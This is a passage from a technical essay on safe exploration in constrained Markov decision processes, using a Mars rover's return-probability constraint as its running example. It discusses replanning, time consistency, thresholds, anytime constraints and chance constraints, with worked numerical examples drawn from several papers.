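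Sampling avoids the average model. The planner draws environments from the belief, computes the chance of return in each one for a fixed pair of policies, and averages the results. This keeps all the correlations, so it would give about 0.99 for the fifty climbs that depend on the same sand. The estimate has statistical error, which matters at strict safety levels. If the true figure is 0.99 and the rover either always or never gets home in each environment, the planner typically needs about 1,100 samples to be 99 per cent confident that the figure is at least 0.98.

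Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, tested policies in this way when even the sampled environments had to be learned from trial runs. They used one set of environments to find a policy and a separate set to certify it. In most of their benchmarks, including a drone flying in uncertain wind, each set had 300 environments. They could then state with 99 per cent confidence that at most 2.7 per cent of new environments would give a result below the guaranteed level. The measured share was 0.5 per cent or less. Discarding the five worst samples can raise the guaranteed level, but it also raises the limit on the share of results below that level from 2.7 to 5.2 per cent.

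For a rover, 300 environments would not be enough to certify a 0.98 chance of return. Even if the guaranteed chance of return were 0.99, the average over environments could be as low as 0.973 × 0.99, or about 0.963. But the certificate doesn't depend on the number of states or on how the planner found the policy, so sampling could complement the penalised program. A planner could run the program at a lower nominal level, such as 0.8, and use fresh samples to check whether the resulting policy achieves 0.98.

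Finding a good policy from samples is harder than checking one. In one of their methods, Schnitzer and colleagues merge the sampled environments into a range for each transition probability and plan for the worst case. They note that this can be overly cautious because it takes the worst value of each transition separately. Like the average model, the merged model loses the correlations between transition probabilities.

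For each state and time, Su and Petrik's algorithm computes the joint probability of being in that state and of each environment being the true one, and it uses these probabilities as weights when choosing an action. Once a rover has passed the first climb, the algorithm would give no weight to environments in which the rover's wheels don't grip. The weights depend on the policy, so the algorithm alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy. The average return never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm can stop at a policy that only simultaneous changes in several states would improve.

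In tests, the method took roughly 3 to 10 times as long as planning with the average model. It halved the average loss on a small pest-control problem, from 2,147 to 1,067, but brought no improvement on an inventory problem. The method maximises a single average, so using it for safe exploration would also require a way to impose the return constraint.

The workshop paper's iterated correction handles a constraint, and its figures are exact at a fixed point. Besides the oscillation and sampling described earlier, another drawback is that a correction computed for one policy isn't a bound for another. In the ramp example, the first round valued repeated attempts at 1 when the true value was 0.8. A planner that stops early can therefore get an optimistic figure, which the penalised program never produces.

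The most thorough remedy is to plan with the full belief and update it along every possible run. Bordais and Raskin give an algorithm that approximates the best average to any chosen precision. It drops environments once the evidence rules them out or makes them very unlikely. The algorithm needs memory polynomial in the size of the problem if the probabilities are written in unary, where a number's length equals its value, and exponential memory in the usual notation. Even when the memory is polynomial, the running time may still be exponential, which is too slow for a rover that has to replan at every step.

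### What a tighter bound would not change

If the belief is right, the looseness can only make the program's safety figure too low. But δ applies to an average over environments, which can still make a policy look safer than it is. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026), which covers an extension of the problem to agents that cannot fully observe their own state, warns that a policy with a good average can perform poorly in one of the candidate models. In the example of fifty climbs on the same sand, an exact method would correct the penalised value from 0 to 0.99 and approve the route at δ = 0.98, even though the rover would have no chance of getting home in one environment out of a hundred.

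## Running the program step after step

The penalised program produces a complete plan, but Moldovan and Abbeel's agent carries out only the first action. It then observes its surroundings, updates its belief and solves the program again. Replanning lets the agent use what it has just learned, but also gives it a new risk allowance at every step, so the safety level δ applies to each plan separately and not to the whole run.

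### One pass of the algorithm

The user supplies a prior belief, the discount factor γ, the safety level δ and a rule that turns any belief into exploration bonuses. The agent then repeats six steps.

1. It observes its surroundings and takes its current state as home.
2. It updates its belief β with what it has observed.
3. From the new belief, it computes the exploration bonus ξ(s,a) and the uncertainty penalty σ(s,a) for every action in every state.
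4. It solves the first program, which gives a return policy and the return values v(s).
5. It solves the second program, which gives the outbound policy π_o with the highest total of rewards and bonuses among those that meet the return constraint.
6. It picks one of the actions that π_o might take in the current state, and takes it.

The agent stops when every bonus is zero, because there is then nothing left to explore.

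Updating the belief can change which moves the constraint permits. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grid worlds, the agent at first rejects a step to the south-east because it knows of no way back. After seeing more of the map, it finds that the step is safe. In the same world, an explorer without the constraint gets stuck on its third move.

The stopping rule won't always end the run. If the only unseen ground lies below a cliff that the agent isn't allowed to descend, the bonuses there stay positive and the agent replans forever. The bonuses also stay positive if every measurement contains some error, as in the Mars simulation, which ran for a fixed number of steps.

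### Removing the random choice

The best outbound policy usually randomises, as in the survey-or-pit example, where the rover entered the pit with probability 1/81 at each step. Moldovan and Abbeel found that such policies sometimes produced random walks that explored inefficiently.

A fixed randomised rule makes a new random choice each time the agent visits a state where the rule randomises, and may do so forever. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that some optimal policy needs far less randomness if it may also depend on the time. Randomisation then adds at most as many actions as there are constraints. For the survey-or-pit problem with γ = δ = 0.9, a single random choice is enough. The rover surveys for 20 steps, enters the pit on the 21st with probability 0.14, and otherwise enters on the 22nd. This policy earns the full 18.9.

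Moldovan and Abbeel remove the randomness altogether. Let u(s) be the planned policy's total in the return constraint when it starts from state s, so that u(home) is the lower bound on its chance of return. The safety value of taking action a first and then following the plan is

q(s,a) = (1−γ)·v(s) + γσ(s,a) + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a)·u(s').

In the current state, the agent chooses the action with the highest q among those the plan takes with positive probability. This can't lower the safety value, because u(home) is the probability-weighted average of q(home,a) over those actions, and the highest q is at least that average. So if the plan meets the constraint, it still does when this choice is its first action.

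The printed algorithm omits the factor γ before the sum, although the second program discounts its transitions. In the survey-or-pit example, the correct values are 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 for surveying and 0.1 for entering the pit, while the printed formula gives 1.0 and 0.1. The choice is the same here, and with γ = 0.999 the omission would change it only when two actions are almost equally safe. But without γ, the value is no longer a lower bound on the chance of return.

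This choice reduces exploration. The rover in the example would now survey at every step and earn 10 instead of 18.9. It would do the same at any safety level above 0.1, because the plan then always gives surveying some probability. At 0.1 or below, the plan enters the pit with certainty, which leaves no safer action to choose. The agent therefore takes a risk only when its plan includes no safer action in the current state, which can make it more cautious than δ requires.

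### What happens when home moves

The algorithm treats home as wherever the agent is when it plans, rather than as the fixed place in the definition of a δ-safe policy. This helps in practice because an agent that can wait where it is without risk always has at least one permitted plan. But the return policy leads only to the place where the agent last planned. If operators want the rover back at its landing site, they have to solve the first program again with the landing site as home.

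The algorithm also doesn't record that a way back has been lost. If the rover slides into a crater, the crater floor becomes its home at the next step. Waiting there has a return probability of 1, so the program's constraint is still satisfied.

At δ = 1, changing the home state does not weaken the guarantee of return. Moldovan and Abbeel's workshop paper required that the agent be able to undo every move with certainty. Such an agent can retrace its whole journey, and it stays within a region where every state is reachable from every other.

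When δ is below 1, the risk of not getting back can grow with each step. Suppose a rover goes down a series of terraces, and each climb back succeeds with a known probability of 0.98 and otherwise strands it. Going down one terrace and waiting there meets the constraint at δ = 0.98. That terrace then becomes home, so the next descent meets the constraint too. After 35 descents, the chance of getting back to the top is 0.98^35, or about 0.49. If home stayed fixed at the top, the program would reject the second descent, because the chance of return from the second terrace is about 0.96, which is below δ.

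Fixing home would not prevent every such loss. Suppose instead that the rover crosses a row of ledges, each with a known 2 per cent chance of stranding it on the way out, and that the way back is safe. A rover that has crossed one ledge can certainly get home, so even a program with a fixed home would let it risk the next. Its chance of making 35 crossings without being stranded is again 0.49. If the row never ended and γ were 0.999, the chance that the rover could still return when recalled would be only about 0.05, even though each plan on its own would meet the constraint at 0.98.

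These examples are extreme because the rover uses its whole allowance at every step. Many real plans would use little of it on the next move, and part of the risk may come from one unknown fact that the rover soon learns. But the algorithm does not limit the total risk over all steps.

### Why an average constraint changes when the agent replans

In planning without constraints, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches. This is Bellman's principle, and it means that an agent that replans on the way has no reason to change its policy. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that the principle can fail when a constraint applies to an average.

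Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyse Haviv's example. The goal is a high reward, but the agent may spend on average at most 0.125 of its time in bad states. From the start, it goes with probability ½ to a region where it spends 0.2 of its time in bad states, whatever it does. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where it chooses between two regions.

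- Action a earns 10 per step, with 0.05 of the time in bad states.
- Action b earns 20 per step, with 0.1 of the time in bad states.

Measured from the start, action a gives an average of ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.125, which is just within the limit. Action b gives 0.15, which is too much, so the optimal plan is to take a. But an agent that replans at y with the original limit finds that b uses only 0.1 and earns twice as much, so it switches. If it always replans this way, its average measured from the start is 0.15, which breaks the limit.

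Chong and colleagues show that the original plan remains optimal at y if the limit changes to account for the other branch. The limit that remains at y is

(original limit − chance of going elsewhere × bad time there) / chance of reaching y.

Here this is (0.125 − ½ × 0.2)/½ = 0.05, which permits only action a.

The remaining limit can also be far too loose. In the paper's "squander or save" example, a person wants to spend at most 0.3 of the time broke, on average, and has a small chance ε of winning a lottery. Someone who doesn't win can't buy a yacht within the limit, because that would raise the figure to 0.4. Without the yacht the figure is 0.2, and the formula assigns all of the unused limit to the rare case of winning. For ε = 0.01, the remaining limit after a win is (0.3 − 0.99 × 0.2)/0.01 = 10.2. Nobody can be broke more than all of the time, so this limit rules nothing out. Chong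 and colleagues find that for any ε below 1/11, the optimal plan is to squander the winnings.

A rover's plan can have the same defect. If the rover has a 1 per cent chance of sliding into a valley, a plan with δ = 0.98 can send it from there into an inescapable pit. This lowers the overall return probability by at most 0.01, so the plan still meets its limit. If the rover replanned in the valley with a fresh allowance, the new plan would not deliberately send it into the pit. Renewing the allowance prevents recklessness in unlikely situations, but it also allows repeated risks to add up.

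Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call this kind of recklessness "stochastic self-destruction". Their example is a rover that can drive through either of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A is more rewarding but has an even chance of being rocky, and driving through it if it is rocky causes 10 units of wheel damage. Expected damage must not exceed 5. The rover's reading of the tunnel is right four times in five. After a reading of "rocky", the expected damage from tunnel A is 8, and after "not rocky" it is 2. The average is 5, which meets the limit, so the optimal plan drives through tunnel A even after a reading of "rocky".

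Replanning avoids that damage but can be inefficient, because the rover takes its first action as part of a plan that it then abandons. In a simplified version of the example, the original plan has an expected reward of 12, and a policy that chooses B at the start has an expected reward of 10. A rover that starts towards A and replans after the reading earns less than 10 on average.

### Carrying the allowance forward

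One remedy is to treat the unspent allowance as part of the agent's state. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) lets the planner choose an action together with a risk limit for each state that might follow. When risk is measured by an average, the immediate risk plus the average of the new limits must not exceed the current limit. The agent then carries forward the limit for the state it actually reaches. In Haviv's example, the planner assigns a limit of 0.2 to the first region and 0.05 to y, which average 0.125. Chow and Pavone apply the method to "squander or save".

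The same idea works for the return requirement if home stays fixed. Let d(s) be the safety total that the agent still has to achieve from state s, starting with d(home) = δ. Each action must satisfy

(1−γ)·v(s) + γσ(s,a) + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a)·d(s') ≥ d(s).

For the rover facing the row of ledges, the first crossing is still possible at δ = 0.98. The planner requires nothing from the state where the rover is stranded, so it must require about 0.99998 from the far side. The second crossing would then fail the test, because the rover has already used its allowance on the first.

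Carrying the limit forward takes more computation, because the planner has to solve the problem for every combination of state and remaining limit. Different observations of the terrain also lead to different return probabilities, so the planner has to divide the requirement among possible observations as well as possible next states. This means planning for how the belief may change, which the average model was meant to avoid.

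Ho and colleagues use a stricter rule. The planner subtracts each action's expected cost from the allowance, and the expected future cost must stay within the remainder after every possible history. With discounting, the planner also divides the remainder by γ at each step. Low damage in one branch can therefore no longer offset high damage in another. After a reading of "rocky", the rover in the cave still has its full allowance of 5, so the rule forbids tunnel A, where the expected damage is 8. Ho and colleagues also prove that if any policy meets these conditions, some optimal policy makes no random choices, so no later step is needed to remove them.

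This rule can exclude too many policies. In Haviv's example it would permit none, because half of the runs enter a region with a figure of 0.2, above the limit of 0.125. Chong and colleagues point out the same problem with Haviv's proposal to apply the limit to every run instead of to the average.

The main objection to carrying the allowance forward is that it makes the current decision depend on things that can no longer happen. At y, the agent knows that it has avoided the first region, yet the risk in that region is the only reason it is not allowed to take action b. To address this objection, Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only the consequences that a decision can affect, which here means setting limits for the two regions that the agent can choose between at y. The agent then takes b, whether it plans at the start or at y.

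Renewing δ at every step has a similar effect, since each plan's limit covers only what may happen from then on. Haviv's agent, however, makes one decision, while a rover makes thousands. Judging each decision separately is reasonable if the aim is to prevent reckless choices, but it doesn't control the chance of losing the rover over a whole mission. An owner who wants to control that chance has to carry the allowance forward, even if this means counting risks that the rover has already survived.

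### Tests in random grid worlds

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm in random versions of their grid world, where the agent sees the exact heights of neighbouring squares. They made a random fraction of the squares inaccessible, which controlled how easily the agent could get trapped. They then measured what fraction of the grid each explorer uncovered.

| Grid size | Number of runs |
|---|---|
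| 10 × 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 × 20 | 500 |
| 30 × 30 | 100 |
| 40 × 40 | 20 |

They compared the safe explorer with three explorers that had no return constraint. The first used the same modified R-MAX bonus as the safe explorer, which is proportional to the number of unseen squares a move would reveal. The second used the original R-MAX, and the third used a bonus-based exploration method by Kolter and Ng. The last two behaved identically because a single visit to a square reveals the result of every move out of it.

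Adding the constraint increased the fraction of the grid that the agent uncovered, because the unconstrained explorers often lost access to most of the grid early on. Moldovan and Abbeel call this result somewhat counter-intuitive, since a constraint can only reduce the available plans. The most informative comparison is with the version of R-MAX that uses the same bonus, because only the constraint differs. The evidence is weakest for the largest grids, where each quarter of the results consists of only five runs.

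### The Mars simulation

In the second experiment, on the map of 5,000 squares of Martian terrain, the rover could move to a neighbouring square if the slope was between 45 degrees down and 5 degrees up. Its prior belief came from a smoothed version of the orbital height map, with extra uncertainty where the ground was rough. Its own measurements had a typical error of about 1 millimetre per metre of distance, or about 2 centimetres at 20 metres, compared with 25 centimetres for the orbital data.

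The exploration bonus rewarded the rover for getting close to squares whose heights it did not know well. Each square added the variance of its height under the belief, divided by the variance of a measurement from the rover's new position. If the rover's uncertainty about a square is 25 centimetres, the square adds about 142 from 20 metres away and about 1.5 from 200 metres away.

Each simulation lasted 15,000 steps. Moldovan and Abbeel measured progress by how much the entropy, or uncertainty, of the rover's height map fell.

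| Setting | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
| δ = 0.98, average model without a penalty | As poor as without a constraint | 2.55 ± 0.42 |
| No return constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

The rover learned more than twice as much at δ = 0.98 as it did without the constraint, and 11 times as much at δ = 0.70. Lowering δ helped because it let the rover explore more ground, but the rover learned less without the constraint than at any of the three levels because it soon got stuck in a crater.

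The constraint without a penalty failed because the average model treats retries as independent. Every slope in the simulation has a nonzero chance of being passable, so the model gives a return probability of 1 from everywhere, even the bottom of a crater. The constraint therefore excludes nothing for any δ, except through rounding in the solver.

These figures measure how much the rover learned, not how often it returns to where it started. To measure how often it returns, an experimenter would draw many environments from the belief, let the rover explore each one, recall it at random times and count how often it gets back. Moldovan and Abbeel report no such count in either experiment. For Mars, they give one entropy figure per setting, all from the same area, so it is unclear how much the results would vary elsewhere. A drop in entropy also doesn't show how much area the rover covered,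 because measuring the same square repeatedly keeps lowering entropy.

The simulation suggests that the rover took much less risk than the program allowed. If it had lost 30 per cent of its chance of return at every step, as δ = 0.70 permits in the worst case, it would have had less than a 3 per cent chance left after ten steps and could hardly have learned so much more than the unconstrained rover. The penalty overstates the risk of failure, and the rule for removing randomness favours safety. But the guarantee does not establish how safe the rover was. To keep a 0.98 chance of return over 15,000 steps, the rover could have lost only about 0.0000013 of that chance per step on average, far less than the 30 per cent the guarantee allows. In this experiment, δ is more useful for setting how boldly the rover explores than for estimating whether it can return.

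### The cost of replanning

Moldovan and Abbeel describe their method as almost as efficient as planning in a known MDP, but the agent has to plan again after every step. At the average times in the table, computing 15,000 steps takes about 24 hours at δ = 0.98 and 46 hours at δ = 0.90, compared with just under 7 hours without the constraint. Planning at δ = 0.98 took more than twice as long with the penalty as without it, even though the penalty changes only the weights in the program, so the time doesn't depend only on the program's size.

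Planning would delay this rover only slightly. The rover needs about 16.6 minutes to cross one square at top speed, and planning adds at most about 1 per cent to that on average, though a rover's own computer could be slower than the one used in these tests. Numerical accuracy may be a greater concern. Moldovan and Abbeel limited the solver's precision to 10⁻⁶ to avoid instability. If each of the 5,000 flow equations were off by that amount, the errors together could shift the computed return probability by 0.005, a quarter of the 0.02 chance of not returning that δ = 0.98 allows.

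Replanning less often would reduce computing time and give the agent fewer new allowances. With a new plan every 100 steps, the Mars rover would have planned 150 times instead of 15,000. But it would have reacted more slowly to what it saw, and using the full allowance all 150 times at δ = 0.98 would still leave a return probability of only about 0.05.

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) object that solving a large linear program at every step is demanding even for small state spaces. Their alternative, SafeMDP, assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads but doesn't know each state's safety measure, which must stay above a threshold. SafeMDP estimates this measure with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that lets measurements in one place inform estimates nearby.

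1. It finds the states that are almost certainly above the threshold.
2. Among these, it keeps the ones that the agent can reach and from which it can get back to the previous safe set without leaving safe states.
3. From the states that could enlarge the safe set, it picks the one whose safety measure is most uncertain.
4. It sends the agent there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and starts again.

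The method of Turchetta and colleagues uses searches through a known map instead of linear programs. They prove that, with high probability, the agent explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, without getting stuck. This guarantee covers the whole exploration, so the agent doesn't get a new risk allowance at each step. The method requires a starting set of states known to be safe, a limit on how quickly the safety measure can change from one state to the next, and actions whose outcomes are certain, so it can't plan for a rover that may slip at random. It also can't accept a known 2 per cent risk in order to see more.

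Safe exploration is hard to scale even without a linear program. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) calls the amount of computation required a general problem for safe exploration. The running time of its algorithm grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, but the number of states on the edge of the safe region, which the algorithm has to explore, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Moldovan and Abbeel's program has a similar problem. Its 5,000 states describe only the rover's position, and adding eight headings and ten battery levels would raise the number to 400,000.

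## What the guarantee says about a single run

Replanning changes what δ means over a mission, but even one plan carried out to the end promises less about a single run than it may seem to. Suppose the rover knows its environment exactly and never replans. Only the course of the run and the recall time are then left to chance, and the return requirement becomes

E[v*(S_T)] ≥ δ,

where S_T is the state in which recall finds the rover and v*(s) is its best chance of getting home from s. A run that stops at a random recall time thus has a probability of at least δ of getting home.

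Under the formula, a δ-safe policy can leave the agent with no chance of return later in the run, because a high chance early on can make up for it. Moldovan and Abbeel also describe the guarantee informally, saying that if we stopped the policy "at any time", the agent could return with probability δ. That description sounds as if it covers every moment of the run, which is more than the formula guarantees.

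### How the chance of return can fall during a run

Let g(t) be the rover's chance of getting home if recall comes at step t, averaged over what may happen before then. It starts at 1 and never rises, because v* already assumes the best possible choices from each state onwards. Before step t, g is therefore at most 1, and from step t on it is at most g(t). Recall comes before step t with probability 1−γ^t, so the requirement implies δ ≤ (1−γ^t) + γ^t·g(t), or

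g(t) ≥ 1 − (1−δ)/γ^t.

With the Mars settings, γ = 0.999 and δ = 0.98, this guarantees a chance of return of 0.95 at step 1,000, 0.85 at step 2,000 and 0.60 at step 3,000. After about 3,910 steps it guarantees nothing, so a plan that is certain to enter a trap at step 3,911 passes. The bound can't be improved for any single step, because a plan can avoid all risk until step t and then enter a trap with probability (1−δ)/γ^t, which gives a safety level of exactly δ.

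Plans with the same safety level can also spread their risk over time very differently. For the survey-or-pit problem with γ = δ = 0.9, the optimal fixed rule was to enter the pit with probability 1/81 at each step. The table compares this rule with the lottery at the start and the rule that uses a clock.

| Plan with a return probability of about 0.9 | Still at home at step 10 | At step 56 | At step 200 | Chance of return if recall takes 99 steps on average |
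|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter at once with probability 1/9, otherwise never | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Enter with probability 1/81 at each step | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Enter on the 22nd step | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Under the 1/81 rule, the rover is in the pit by step 56 in half of the runs that last that long, and if recall never comes, it always ends up there eventually. The safety level is still 0.9 because it is calculated for recall after 9 steps on average, and only about one run in 365 lasts 56 steps. If the operators leave the rover out for longer than the plan allows for, that safety level no longer holds. The last column gives the safety levels when recall takes 99 steps on average. Only the lottery's stays the same, because all its risk comes at the start.

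The Mars simulation ran for 15,000 steps, much longer than its recall model assumed. With γ = 0.999, only about one run in 3.3 million would last that long. Replanning gives some protection, because the expected time to recall is still 999 steps however long the rover has been out. If the rover replanned at step 3,900, the program would reject the old plan because it led into a trap 11 steps later. But each new plan still accounts for only about the next thousand steps.

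### Why the best plan can include deliberate failures

In the survey-or-pit problem, the rover enters the pit only because its plan sends it there. Only one run in ten ends in the pit, but the pit contributes 10 of the expected reward of 18.9, so the best plan uses all of the permitted chance of failure.

This also happens in problems that nobody designed to show it. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) study plans that minimise cost while keeping the whole run safe with probability at least α. They point out that a run that fails early often has a low cost, so the standard method can lower the average cost by steering some runs into failure.

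The smallest example has a single decision between two actions. The first has cost 0 and always ends in an unsafe state. The second has cost 1 and ends safely half of the time. If α = 0.25, the permitted plan with the lowest average cost chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin, which gives a safety of exactly 0.25 and an average cost of 0.5. Always taking the second action would double the safety to 0.5. Every run that ends safely has cost 1 under either plan, so the coin toss reduces the cost only on runs that end unsafely.

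In a larger example, a simulated delivery robot had to reach a target with a probability of at least 0.6 while using as little power as possible. Under the standard plan, the robot sometimes abandoned the delivery and otherwise took a long, safe route. Its power use in successful runs averaged 21.8. When Schmid and colleagues minimised power use in successful runs only, the robot took more direct routes, failed only when a risky manoeuvre went wrong, and lowered that average to 19.7.

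Four more test environments show where the savings came from. In one with scattered obstacles, the standard plan's average cost over all runs was slightly lower than the new method's, 5.85 against 5.93. But its failed runs averaged only 0.73, because the robot hardly moved, while its successful runs averaged 9.21, compared with 7.04 for the new method. Allowing more risk increased the number of runs in which the robot stayed near the start, but didn't lower the cost of the standard plan's successful runs.

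If the objective ignored unsafe runs, the planner could lower the average cost by making expensive runs fail, which would remove them from the average. Schmid and colleagues instead add a decision at the end of each run about whether to count it. The probability that a run is both safe and counted must be at least α, and the objective is the total cost of the counted runs. Counting unsafe runs doesn't help meet the requirement, so the best solution never counts them. It may also leave out very expensive safe runs, in which case the planner gains nothing by making those runs fail.

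The planner has to know what the run has cost to make the last decision, so the state must include the cost so far. The problem is then an ordinary constrained MDP, but a much larger one. A grid of 50 by 50 positions grew to 562,500 states, and each solution for a fixed trade-off between cost and safety took 80 to 110 seconds. As in the single-decision example, several optimal plans can differ in safety, so finding the safest requires a further optimisation.

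Whether to plan an explorer this way depends on what a failed run is worth. Schmid and colleagues have in mind cases such as an airliner, where the fuel saved by crashing is irrelevant. A rover that has to bring samples home is similar. If only the rewards of returning runs counted, it would never enter the pit. But a rover that sends its data by radio can do valuable work in a crater even if it never gets out. Its owner may want a deliberate one-way trip, provided the owner knows the plan includes one.

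### Forbidding places with a poor way back

An owner who wants return to be possible at every moment can set a threshold κ and forbid every state where v*(s) is below it. The planner deletes x(s,a) from the program whenever action a in state s could lead to a forbidden state. If a state has no actions left, the planner forbids that state too and repeats the process. The program stays linear and gets smaller. The chance of return is then at least κ at every step of every run, whatever the recall time. Moldovan and Abbeel's informal wording suggests this guarantee.

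The disadvantage is that a threshold either forbids a place or permits it without limit. When the pit has a ramp that leads home with probability 0.6, any κ up to 0.6 lets the rover enter at once, which earns 90 and gives an overall return probability of 0.64. With κ = 0.61, the rover is forbidden to enter and earns 10. The average constraint with δ = 0.9 allowed an intermediate plan, in which the rover entered occasionally and earned 32.2.

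Thresholds also apply differently to risks on the way out and risks on the way home. With a threshold of 0.98, a rover may go down to a terrace if the climb back succeeds with probability 0.98, because v* there meets the threshold. It may not cross a ledge with a 2 per cent chance of stranding it, because one possible outcome is a trap, where v* is 0. Any threshold above 0 rules out the crossing, even if the chance of being stranded is one in a million.

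A softer rule applies the threshold to the average return value after each action, Σ_s' p(s'|s,a)·v*(s'). This rule permits the ledge at 0.98, but it also permits a long row of ledges, so the risks can add up as they did with replanning. The rule works better combined with the average constraint. For example, a planner could forbid actions whose average return value is below 0.5 and also require δ = 0.98 overall. The rover could then accept a small risk of slipping but could not drive into the pit on purpose, and the program would still be linear.

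### Requirements that hold with probability one

A planner can require a run to stay within a limit with probability one, instead of limiting an average over runs. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989) studies this requirement, called a sample-path constraint, for the long-run average cost of a run. The usual constraint limits only the expected value of that average.

The expected and sample-path constraints permit different plans when the rover in the survey-or-pit problem must spend at least 0.9 of an endless run at home. Entering the pit at once with probability 0.1 meets the expected constraint and earns 1.9 per step on average, but in one run in ten the rover spends all its time in the pit. The sample-path constraint rules this out because if the rover ever enters the pit, its long-run share of time at home is zero. The only plan it permits is to survey forever,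 which earns 1 per step.

The sample-path constraint is stricter than the expected constraint but easier to handle in one respect. Under the expected constraint, there may be no fixed rule that comes close to the best plan, as the failures with long-run averages showed. The 1989 paper proves that nearly optimal fixed rules exist for the sample-path constraint if some policy meets it and every state is reachable from every other under a suitable policy. It also gives a method based on linear programs for finding these rules. But the reachability condition excludes traps, which are the reason for the return requirement.

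A constraint on a long-run average also can't limit events that happen only a finite number of times. If falling into a crater counts as a single cost of 1, an endless run with one fall has an average cost of zero. For the constraint to cover the fall, the cost has to continue for as long as the rover is stuck.

### Limits that hold throughout every run

For many resources, use must stay within the limit throughout the run, not just on average or by the end. As McMahan and Zhu (2024) put it, "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* defines an anytime constraint, which requires the total cost so far to stay within a budget B at every step, with probability one. Refuelling counts as a negative cost. Avoiding dangerous states is the special case where entering one costs 1 and the budget is 0.

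For traps alone, this special case amounts to requiring return with certainty, and a planner can impose it by deleting moves, as it can with a threshold. The problem becomes hard when costs add up. Suppose a rover passes a row of sites and can take a sample at each, with a known scientific value and a known energy use. The best plan is the most valuable set of samples that the battery allows. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so McMahan and Zhu's problem is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and no randomness. The same choice is easy if the energy limit applies only on average, because the planner can then randomize between two sets of samples, one of which needs more energy than the battery holds.

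With two budgets, even finding a permitted plan is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu prove this with a problem in which the agent must count each number in a list against one of two budgets. If each budget is half of the list's total, a permitted plan exists only if the list can be split into two parts with equal sums, and deciding that is another standard hard problem. So unless P = NP, no fast method can be guaranteed to find a plan that keeps to both budgets and comes within a fixed distance of the best reward.

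An agent with an anytime constraint also needs to remember what it has spent. In one example, the first step costs either B or nothing, with equal probability. At the second step, the agent can collect a reward x at a further cost of B. If it remembers the first cost, it collects the reward whenever the first step was free and earns x/2 on average. Otherwise, it has to refuse every time and earns nothing.

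McMahan and Zhu extend this example to show that a policy that is optimal under an average constraint can exceed the budget by any amount. If the first step costs 50B with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise, its average cost is B/2, and the average constraint allows the agent to collect the reward half of the time. In one run in 200, the agent then incurs a total cost of 51B. Making the large cost rarer and proportionally larger raises this total without limit.

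The example is weak because the agent incurs the first cost whatever it does. No policy could keep within the budget, and the optimal policy adds only B to an unavoidable overrun. Making the first step optional fixes this. Suppose the agent can either wait at no cost or take an action that earns a reward and costs 50B with probability 0.01. The average constraint permits this action, since its expected cost, B/2, is within the budget, while an anytime constraint forbids it. The return requirement can't fail in quite this way, because each run either gets home or doesn't, with no degrees of failure.

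Exact solutions are nevertheless practical when costs come in coarse units. McMahan and Zhu add the total cost so far to the state and remove every action that might push the total over the budget. Any ordinary planning method can then solve the problem, and the time it takes depends on how many different totals can occur. If every site uses a whole number of units of energy and the battery holds 100, there are only 101 totals. With arbitrary costs, the number of totals can double at each step, and a problem with 15 steps took about a minute.

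To avoid this growth, McMahan and Zhu round the running total down to a multiple of ε/H, where H is the number of steps. The resulting plan earns at least as much as the best plan within the budget and never exceeds the budget by more than ε. A similar method limits the overrun to a percentage of the budget. With a permitted overrun of 10 per cent, solving a 100-step problem took two seconds.

If the budget is a hard limit, the planner can run the same method with a budget of B−ε. But the reward guarantee is then relative to the best plan for the smaller budget, and that plan may earn far less. For example, if collecting the only valuable sample takes the full battery, any cut to the budget lowers the best reward to zero. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) avoids this by rounding rewards instead of costs. With one constraint,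 its method finds a deterministic plan that stays within the full budget and comes as close as desired to the best reward. It works for average, probability-one and anytime constraints.

That method does not cover limits on the probability of exceeding a budget, which are closer to what δ expresses. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time method for these limits, and it can also combine a fixed number of constraints of different types. The resulting plan earns at least as much reward as the best plan within the limits, but may exceed each limit by ε. For a limit on probability, the chance of exceeding B+ε can be up to ε higher than the permitted chance. To keep the failure probability at or below 0.02, one could therefore set the limit to 0.019 and ε to 0.001, if a slightly larger budget is acceptable.

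### Keeping a time average and adding slack

A planner may want to make the whole run safe with high probability while keeping the ease of working with averages. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, do this for agents that must learn from experience because they don't know the transition probabilities. The agent should stay in a safe set throughout the run with probability at least 1−η. They replace this requirement with a constraint on the average share of time it spends in that set.

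The replacement is much weaker if the required share is also 1−η. A rover that crosses a danger zone for two steps in every 100-step run is in the safe set 98 per cent of the time, but none of its runs is safe throughout. Paternain and colleagues therefore add a slack of ηH/(H+1) to the constraint for a run of H+1 steps, which raises the required share of safe time from 1−η to 1−η/(H+1). For the 100-step run with η = 0.02, the required share is 0.9998.

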